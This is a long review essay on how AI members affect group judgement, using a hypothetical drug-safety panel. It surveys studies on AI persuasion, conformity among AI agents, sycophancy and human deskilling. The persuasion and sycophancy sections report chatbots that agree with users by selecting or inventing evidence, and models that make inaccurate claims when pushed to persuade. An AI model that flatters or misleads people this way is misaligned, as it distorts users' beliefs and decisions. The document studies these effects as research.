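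Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the novice's best source of evidence. Even in a field she doesn't understand, a novice can check some answers once enough time has passed. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If someone's answers keep turning out right, a novice can conclude that this person has knowledge she lacks, without acquiring it herself.

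An AI's record is easy to compile from old cases, but it has to include the kind of question being asked. If 4% of the panel's questions concern kidney patients, the panel would have to check a random sample of 74 past answers to have a 95% chance of including even one about a kidney patient. If that one answer was wrong, a single mistake in 74 would look like bad luck. The panel would do better to check a batch of answers from each group of patients it can think of, though it could still miss a weakness that doesn't match any of those groups. It would have to repeat the checks whenever the supplier changed the model, because the old record covers only the old version. Where harm takes years to appear, the panel can't yet tell whether recent answers were right.

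### Being right and knowing why

Even an excellent track record shows only that the AI tends to be right. Hila argues that a group also needs members who understand why its beliefs are true.

Philosophers have two main accounts of what justifies a belief. Internalists say the believer must have access to good reasons for it. Externalists deny this. The best-known externalist theory, Goldman's reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs, such as normal eyesight or sound reasoning, even if the believer can't explain why the process works.

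Hila thinks a group needs both kinds of justification because no individual has time to examine the grounds for more than a few beliefs. Commuters cross a bridge without knowing any engineering, and the engineers who designed it relied on equations that others had proved. This works because somebody at each point understood the grounds. Hila therefore gives each person a duty to apply the strictest standards in their own area and to keep checking whether the sources they use elsewhere deserve trust.

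Hila argues that a language model can supply only the reliable kind of justification. It passes on what people have already established but can't examine why those claims are well founded. Hila still grants models something like what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which comes from a reliable process without any understanding of why the process is reliable.

A reliabilist could reply that if the AI is right 95% of the time, the panel's beliefs come from a reliable process and are therefore justified. On this view, reasoning about the grounds for a belief is also valuable, but only because good reasoning is reliable.

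Hila answers that reliability can't explain how knowledge grows. An engineer needs to know why a standard exists to revise it when materials change. The panel's file on heart rhythm shows why this matters for recoverability. If the entry contains only "no effect", nobody can tell which new findings would be a reason to reopen it. If it includes the fact that the trials had no patients over 65, a member who sees the drug prescribed to an 80-year-old has a reason to ask again.

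A reliabilist can accept all this and add that understanding is useful because it keeps a group's beliefs accurate over time. The remaining dispute is whether something else could also keep them accurate, such as following up patients and recording how often each kind of ruling turns out wrong. Follow-up can catch errors that nobody understands, but usually only after patients have been harmed. An explanation can reveal a problem earlier if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. Hila notes that the usual methods for explaining a model's answer afterwards often can't show which of several equally plausible accounts is correct.

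It is less clear that people must always supply the understanding. In 2024, Hila described models as passing on what people have already established. That now looks too narrow, because an AI has won the Metaculus Cup by forecasting events that had not yet happened, when nobody had established the answers. Hila could still say that the AI generalised from past data without knowing why its methods worked. But if people understood the subject less well than the AI did, it is unclear how much they could add to the justification of its forecasts.

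### Fluent answers

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think people risk losing track of whether they have any justification for what they believe. They call it "Epistemia" when plausible language replaces evaluating what is true, so that people feel they know something without having judged it themselves. A search engine returns a list of documents that the reader has to compare before deciding which to believe, whereas a language model returns one fluent answer that doesn't show where its sources disagree.

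Their argument also depends on how they think language models work. They describe a model as taking a random walk through a network of words, choosing each next word according to probabilities learned from text. In their view, it has no beliefs or model of the world, and nothing inside it distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. Its answers are sometimes true, they say, because the patterns in the text happened to match the facts.

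This account is contested. Hila also denies that models have reflective knowledge, but thinks they form internal representations of their data, though the nature of these representations is debated. Describing a model's output as a series of probable words doesn't settle the question, because it leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities. A system that worked out how a drug affects the liver and then reported the result one word at a time would fit the same description. And if the patterns "happen" to match the facts on 95% of new questions, a reliabilist would call the process reliable.

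However, the warning about readers doesn't depend on the theory of models. Fluency is poor evidence of truth whether it comes from an AI with an excellent model of the world, an AI with none, or a well-coached human witness. A source also doesn't need beliefs to be worth trusting. Lackey mentions a creationist teacher who doesn't believe in human evolution but teaches it accurately. Her pupils can learn from her, and they need to know whether her lessons are accurate. The panel likewise needs to know whether what its AI says is accurate, and it can't judge that from the quality of the AI's prose.

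### When one member disagrees

Suppose the AI tells a group of five people that a slow-release tablet is safe for patients over 65. One member disagrees. The other four have adopted the AI's answer without forming their own, so their votes add no evidence beyond that answer.

If she has only her own reading of the same trials, then under preemption the panel should adopt the AI's answer and leave her view out of the decision. On the total evidence view, it should count her dissent, which lowers the probability that the AI is right from 95% to 89%. The ruling is the same, but counting her dissent gives the panel a reason to follow up more of the patients who take the tablet. A supporter of preemption should also want to keep a record of such dissents. Zagzebski writes that if she often judged her own church mistaken on particular points, she would begin to doubt that it was generally more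 likely than she was to be right. The panel can't make that judgement about its AI unless someone records when members disagreed with it and who turned out to be right.

The case changes if the fifth member is the pharmacist, who knows that some patients crush the tablet. If people with her kind of direct knowledge are right 99% of the time on such questions, then on the total evidence view she is 84% likely to be right, and the panel should overrule the AI. Preemption can lead to the same result. Elga (2006) says in *Reflection and Disagreement* that completely deferring to an adviser's judgement means believing what the adviser would believe if she also had your extra evidence. The panel should therefore tell the AI that patients crush the tablet and ask again. The pharmacist should report only what she saw, not her conclusion, so that the AI's answer stays independent of hers.

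If the AI still says the tablet is safe, a strict supporter of preemption would accept the answer. Lackey would have the panel ask for an explanation and weigh it against what the pharmacist knows about slow-release coatings. Goldman would have the panel look up how often the AI has been right about patients who take their medicines incorrectly. If the panel has never checked the AI's answers about such patients, the 95% figure comes from other kinds of question and is weak evidence about this one.

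## How do AI members change what a group comes to believe?

An AI member can change what a group believes without winning a vote, because people pick up words and arguments from whoever they talk to. If a member of the drug-safety panel discusses a tablet with the AI for fifteen minutes, she may still write her own answer, but part of it will have come from the AI. If her answer changed, she may have been persuaded by the AI's arguments, or she may only have moved towards what most of the panel was already saying. An AI that agrees with her too readily can also make her more confident in a mistake she made on her own.

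### Settling on a shared description

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of drift with a description game. Each group had 24 players, who all saw the same abstract figure made of seven flat shapes. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the players at random, and each player wrote one English sentence describing the figure. The two partners then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the sentences were in meaning. The human players earned more money for higher scores. Nobody told the players which words to use, so any shared description had to come from these exchanges. The human players knew that some partners might be AIs, but not how many.

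The researchers varied the share of AIs among the players and measured consensus as the average similarity between the players' final descriptions, adjusted for differences in personal style.

| AI share | People and AIs | Final consensus | Compared with people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
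| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The groups with the fewest and the most AIs agreed about equally well. When three of the 24 players were AIs, the AIs moved further towards the people's way of describing the figure than the people moved towards theirs, though with so few AIs this difference could be due to chance. When AIs made up a third or more of the group, the people moved further. In groups with a middling share of AIs, neither side adapted fully to the other, and these groups agreed less.

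In its descriptions, the group with three AIs often used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen AIs listed shapes, using words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far a description likened the figure to something real, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.05. People in the AI-dominated group also said they agreed less with the description their group had settled on.

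The AIs influenced the wording more than their numbers would suggest. When AIs made up a third of the group, Chen and colleagues put their contribution to the final vocabulary at 60.7%. This figure adjusts for there being fewer AIs than people, so 50% would mean that an AI and a person contributed equally. Each AI therefore contributed, on average, about one and a half times as much as a person to spreading the words that lasted. Without the adjustment, the eight AIs would account for roughly 44% of the early uses of those words.

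The researchers attribute this influence to two differences between the AIs and the people. The AIs were copies of one model, so their first descriptions were much more alike than the people's. The AIs also changed their descriptions less during the game, while the people adopted more of their partners' wording in the first twenty rounds. A person who met several AIs in turn kept hearing nearly the same description, and each time had a reason to move a little closer to it.

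To test the second part of this explanation, the researchers gave the AIs different instructions at the one-third share. AIs told to keep their own wording lowered consensus by a further 9.6%, and the ratio of their influence over the ideas in the final descriptions to their influence over the words more than doubled. AIs told to imitate their partners left consensus about the same, and the ratio fell by 43%. With a smaller, weaker model, consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725. The weaker AIs didn't describe the figure consistently enough from round to round to pull the people towards their descriptions. A more capable AI may have more influence even when it isn't trying to persuade anyone, though this comparison covers only two models.

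People resisted the AIs somewhat. When asked afterwards about a sample of their exchanges, they were less willing to adopt a description they thought came from an AI, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. They were more willing to adopt one that was close to what the whole group was saying. These two tendencies conflict when most of the group is AI. The reluctance disappeared in the group with eighteen AIs, but that group had only six people.

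Judging by the participant numbers, the researchers ran only one group of 24 for each share of AI members. One group might agree better than another by luck, so the dip in agreement at the middle shares needs to be replicated with more groups. The game also paid people to agree, which a drug-safety panel should not do. Most importantly, the task had no true answer. Calling a shape "a sitting rabbit" is no more correct than calling it "a square and some triangles", so the experiment shows that AIs influence a group but can't show whether they lead it into error.

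One of the panel's six members is an AI, which puts its share of AIs between the two lowest nonzero shares in the experiment. But the AI's share of the discussion could be much larger. If each of the five people prepares for the meeting by consulting a separate copy of the same AI, they bring five similar AI opinions into the discussion.

### How AIs yield to one another

A panel that replaced some of its people with AIs would also need to know whether those AIs would disagree with a mistaken majority. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of AIs choosing between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one randomly selected AI was shown which opinion each of the others supported and then chose which to support itself. The AIs gave no reasons and had no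 memory of earlier steps. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

One formula fitted nearly all the results. Let *m* be the share of the group supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an AI chooses A is

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

*β* is the strength of the majority's pull, and *h* is the model's own leaning, which is positive if the model favours A. Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and with any outside magnetic field.

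Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. If the others are evenly split, an AI chooses A 69% of the time, and a large group that starts evenly split ends up almost entirely on A's side. But if more than about 72% of the group supports B at the start, the group settles with about 94% supporting B. Every member still leans towards A, and each would usually say so if the others were evenly divided. The group stays where it is because each member sees the rest. In the theory, this can happen only if *β* is above 1 and the leaning is weaker than

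√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

which is about 0.27 when *β* is 2. For Google's Gemma 3 27B model, more than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition.

Outsiders can exploit this weakness. The researchers added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. On renewable energy, where the model's own leaning was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents changed the ordinary agents' opinion only temporarily. But on the choice between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", 35 stubborn agents were enough to win over the ordinary agents, who kept their new opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. The panel's false January entry on heart rhythm could persist in a similar way among AIs that consult one another's answers, even after the supplier had corrected the original fault.

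These were mostly matters of opinion, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy, and its commercial models were small. The AIs also had no information except other AIs' opinions. Step-by-step reasoning may reduce conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed to a majority of unstated identity 13.3% of the time when they gave only an answer and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned step by step first. Labeling the majority as fellow AIs raised conformity by about four percentage points in models that gave only an answer. With step-by-step reasoning, the increase was only 1.4 points and could have been chance.

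### Persuasion

An AI that sets out to change someone's mind has more influence than one that only takes part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 conversations. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

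The AIs moved their partners' ratings about 13 points further than the control conversation did. By the same measure, ordinary people recruited online moved them 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then reached 9.7 points, which was still below the AI's score, and the improvement could have been chance.

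The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Debaters typically took about a minute and a half to write some 54 words, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words almost instantly. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the different kinds of persuader, human and AI, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

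The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt the partner had lied or made things up (0.05).

Earlier experiments suggested that AI models can become less accurate as they become more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, then checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. But the same instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the studies.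 Under the combination of settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many claims probably starts making false ones when it runs out of good ones. Training models to copy successful conversations made their claims more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same, so accuracy and persuasiveness don't have to conflict.

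These results concern political opinions, and people might have less room to change their minds on a question about liver damage. Five to ten months later, the AIs' effect in the 2026 study had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a panel files its ruling on the day of the vote, so even a short-lived belief could do lasting harm.

Persuasion also changed what people did with their money. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

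### An AI that agrees too readily

Persuasion moves people towards the AI's position, while sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user, pushes each person further in the direction they were already going. Training encourages sycophancy because users tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Cheng and colleagues found the same year that sycophantic AI made people in personal conflicts surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes both sets of results and notes that participants preferred or trusted the sycophantic systems more.

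Batista and Griffiths tested whether an AI's agreement keeps people from finding the truth. They asked 557 people to discover the rule behind a set of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone might guess that the numbers go up by two. If the AI then offers 8-10-12, the guess seems right, whereas 2-8-14 would show that it is wrong. Both sets obey the true rule, so an AI can reinforce a wrong guess without showing anything false.

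Among people who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5% found it. That fell to 8.4% when the researchers told the AI to confirm each person's guess, and to 5.9% when they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 no instructions about which examples to choose. GPT-5.1 without those instructions also raised people's confidence about as much as the AI told to confirm their guesses. The comparison with random examples was exploratory, and more people in the random-examples group left before giving a final confidence rating, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

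Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can happen even to an unbiased person. They imagine a user who follows the rules of probability exactly but thinks the AI chooses its examples without regard to her guess. Each example that fits her guess then looks like independent support for it. Averaged over many such users, belief in each possible rule stays where it was after the first clue. If a fifth of users started with the right rule in mind, about a fifth would end up believing it, but nearly all users, right or wrong, would become much more confident.

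Prompted by reports of people who came to hold outlandish beliefs after talking to chatbots for weeks, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user begins by thinking two competing claims equally likely. Each round, she states one of them as her opinion, chosen with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it.

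If the user thinks the chatbot is impartial, each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so twelve more reports on one side than the other take her from 50% to over 99% confidence. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users passed 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds. Even when it was sycophantic only a tenth of the time, more users passed that level than with an impartial chatbot.

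Making the chatbot truthful helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still mislead the user by choosing which true evidence to report. When a user states the false claim, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, and a fully sycophantic chatbot can report that piece. An impartial chatbot would report evidence for the false claim only 40% of the time.

The researchers also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. These users came to false beliefs much less often than unsuspecting users. But when the chatbot was sycophantic between a tenth and half of the time, they still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. When it was sycophantic more often than that, they noticed and stopped trusting it. A sycophantic chatbot that said only true things misled these users more often than one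 that made things up, perhaps because sycophancy is harder to detect when it consists of selected facts.

The first kind of user is "ideal," as the paper's title puts it, only in her reasoning, because she starts from a false assumption about her source. The second kind can also be misled, but probability theory limits how often. If her expectations about how often chatbots are sycophantic are correct, then averaged over all the chatbots she might meet, she can reach 99% confidence in a false claim in at most about one conversation in 99. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. Their simulation shows that sycophancy could produce such beliefs, but not how many of the reported cases it caused.

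Sycophancy can mislead a panel. Suppose a member tells the AI what she thinks and then asks for its view. If the AI always gives its own answer, its agreement raises the probability that she is right from 70% to 98%. If it automatically agrees with her 60% of the time and gives its own answer otherwise, its agreement raises the probability only to 79%. A member who doesn't know the AI does this will be far too confident. And if all five members consult the AI privately, two who disagree with each other may each come to the meeting believing that the AI agrees with them.

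### Can conversation correct false beliefs?

Conversation with an AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an AI weakened participants' belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed them for two months. A sycophantic AI would not have done this, because changing participants' minds required contradicting them.

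Later work confirms that AI can change such beliefs, both toward the truth and away from it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Costello and others found that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The same method can therefore correct a false belief or create one, depending on which side the AI argues for.

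The panel's AI argues for the right side 95% of the time, so talking to it should correct many more individual errors than it causes. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. If the AI persuaded the same share of panel members who disagreed with it, whether it was right or wrong, each member would be right 82% of the time instead of 70%. But when the AI was wrong, an average of only 1.8 of the five members would still oppose it, instead of 3.5. If overruling the AI took all five votes, the panel would correct about 3 of the AI's 500 errors in 10,000 questions, compared with 84 if the members had voted before the conversation. This is almost the same effect as if each member had copied the AI's answer half the time.

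The 48 per cent figure is for political opinions and may be too high for drug safety, where members can check some claims against trials. In the persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims were associated with changes of mind about as strongly as accurate ones, so there is little reason to expect that bad arguments would convince fewer people and lower the figure when the AI is wrong.

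## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

A panel member may still judge the next drug well after the AI argues her out of a correct answer. Relying on the AI for years could do more lasting damage by making her a worse judge even when she works alone. The calculations so far assume that the five people stay 70% accurate however long they work with the AI. Several experiments suggest that people who have used AI do worse without it, but "worse" can refer to different effects, and each needs its own kind of test.

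| Effect | What it would look like on the panel | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of an existing skill | A member who used to read liver test results well no longer can | Testing the same people without AI before and after a long period of use, alongside similar people who never used it |
| Failure to acquire a skill | A new member never learns to read them | Assigning learners at random to practise with or without AI, then testing everyone without it |
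| Reduced persistence | A member could work out the answer but gives up early | The same random assignment, with a count of how often people give up as well as how often they are wrong |
| Reduced checking | A member could spot the AI's mistake but doesn't look for it | Comparing people with and without AI on questions the AI gets wrong |

Losing an ability through lack of practice is usually called deskilling. Checking less leads to overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answer when one's own judgement or a check would have given the right one.

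Losing a skill, never learning it and giving up sooner are easy to confuse because they all lead to low scores when people work without the AI, but they call for different remedies. A member who has lost a skill needs retraining, while motivation may be enough for one who has stopped trying.

### Do experienced people lose skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for detecting growths in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before its introduction with those done without it afterwards.

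In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations. This was below their rate before the AI arrived, though the difference could be chance. A hospital that compared only the days with and without AI would still conclude that the AI was helping. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in the same way, because the doctors in those trials were also used to having AI when they worked without it.

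The centres also got busier during this time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let them see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the doctors were hurrying, they would have missed more adenomas, and the AI might have caught some of these when it was on. That would produce the same three percentages. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

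The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started high, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

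Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average. In arguing that the passage of time can't explain their results, Budzyń and colleagues say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in three months. They suspect that the doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the AI. They also cite an experiment on breast screening in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Researchers could separate lost skill from lost attention by giving doctors recorded examinations, plenty of time and a reward for each adenoma they found.

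Other specialists read the colonoscopy evidence differently. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy.

Older software provides a clearer case of forgetting. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Ten years without practice is more likely to cause a real loss of skill than three months, but no current type of AI system has been in use that long.

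### Do learners fail to acquire skills?

There is better evidence about how AI affects people learning a skill than about whether relying on it makes people lose skills they already have. Researchers can assign students to practise for an hour with or without AI, but it is hard to run the same experiment on doctors for ten years.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. PsyPost reports that the experiment took place over four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey. One group practised with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, a second used a GPT-4 tutor with instructions designed to protect their learning, and a third had no AI.

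The chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the chatbot got grades 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The researchers found that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch", and that the tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm.

The tutor didn't clearly help either. Tsipursky (2026) notes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that students who used the tutor more than doubled their practice grades but did not do significantly better than the control group on the exam, so practice results were a very poor guide to learning with either tool. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI, even high achievers, were overly optimistic about their learning. A panel therefore couldn't rely on its new members to notice that they weren't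 learning.

Adults learning a skill for work showed a similar loss. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower, about 15% of the available marks. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, a slightly larger gap. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance.

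The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. The typical programmer in the AI group ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three in the other group. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to diagnose errors by fixing them without help. This comparison was exploratory, but it matters for groups that include both people and AI systems, because people need to be able to diagnose errors to catch an AI's mistakes.

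The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the AI. Of the 24 people they classified, twelve had asked it for explanations or put conceptual questions to it. They averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other twelve had relied on it to write or fix their code and averaged about 33%. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, so the results don't show that anyone could score 69% by asking better questions.

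Measuring what people can do without AI is becoming difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that nobody cheated. A panel whose members can answer test questions at home would have the same problem.

### Do people give up sooner?

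Some questions take a panel member hours of reading, and if she gives up early she will probably adopt the AI's answer. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online to test whether AI help makes people give up more easily.

In the first experiment, participants worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group could use OpenAI's GPT-5 for twelve problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and both groups did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers could count how often people gave up as well as how often they were wrong. The second experiment repeated the first with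 improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The exclusions, which also covered failed attention checks, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an earlier test taken without AI, and the gap in solving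 between the groups fell from 17 points to 6.

All three experiments found that people solved fewer problems alone after using AI. The evidence on persistence is less consistent, because the difference in how often people skipped problems in the second experiment could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who used AI only for hints may have hidden an effect among those who used it for answers. In that experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mostly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

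As with the programmers, people chose how to use the AI, and this choice seems to have mattered. Participants who had the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had help from AI, so the difference must come mostly from the kind of people who turn help down. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but its three easy problems may not have measured determination well.

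*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants used AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked for its help did worse once it was gone.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might give up. After a few instant answers, a problem that takes two minutes may feel unreasonably slow. People who haven't worked on their own may also not learn what they can do. The first effect could wear off by the next morning, while the second could grow with months of use. The experiments can't show whether either happens, because participants used the AI for only 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards. The South China Morning Post's *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026) says that a study whose description matches this one found harm "in the long run", but nobody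 has measured that.

The participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on right answers and they could skip problems without penalty. People deciding whether a medicine is safe should have stronger reasons to keep going, though they are also more likely to be tired.

### Do people check less while the AI is there?

People can keep their skill and determination and still fail to use them once an AI has given an answer, as happened to the chess players whose AI began giving bad advice. Tsipursky describes a study of 758 knowledge workers with the same problem. On 18 consulting tasks that suited the AI, people who used it did more work, worked faster and produced better answers. On one task that researchers chose because it was beyond the AI, people with AI were 19% less likely to find the right solution than people without it. They hadn't had time to lose any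 professional knowledge, so their mistakes came from how they used the AI's answer.

This effect could appear in the panel on the first day, and it would be easy to miss because the members would pass any test they took without AI. To measure it, the panel would need to mix questions that the AI gets wrong with ordinary ones and have members answer them while they are using the AI.

### People who improved

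AI can also leave people better at working alone. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents at one firm, where an AI suggested replies during conversations. Agents with the AI resolved 15% more problems per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the AI went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement. They had apparently learned some of their best colleagues' habits.

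The outages were not a planned experiment, and the agents' work is unlike mathematics. But the agents saw how each customer reacted to a reply and could adjust the next one, while a student copying a solution gets no such feedback. Tsipursky suggests that this feedback may explain the different results, though no study has tested it directly.

Students can also learn from AI when it gives hints. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who received hints from ChatGPT improved by 17% on mathematics problems, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Hints written by human tutors produced similar gains, with no statistically significant difference. The results may differ from those of the Turkish experiment partly because this study compared hints with no help, which is easier to beat than ordinary classroom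 practice. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) bases its conclusion on a trial in UK classrooms, where an AI tutor, supervised by a human tutor, guided students towards finding their own mistakes.

Professional players of the board game Go began to study with programs stronger than any human soon after 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used such a program to grade more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. Players made better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried new moves more often, and those new moves were better than before.

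Professionals play their tournament games without AI, so these moves show what they could do alone. The study has no control group of professionals who never saw the programs, and a program may give high grades to moves that players learned from similar programs. Even so, the study is strong evidence against the idea that people inevitably get worse at something once a machine does it better.

Go professionals are unusual because their careers depend on playing well without help. They can use AI to review a lost game, but not during the next one. Results from competitive programmers suggest that this may matter. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce any limit on AI. Among users with no link to the major international programming contests, those whose practice records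 showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly. This relationship didn't appear among users on the contests' team lists.

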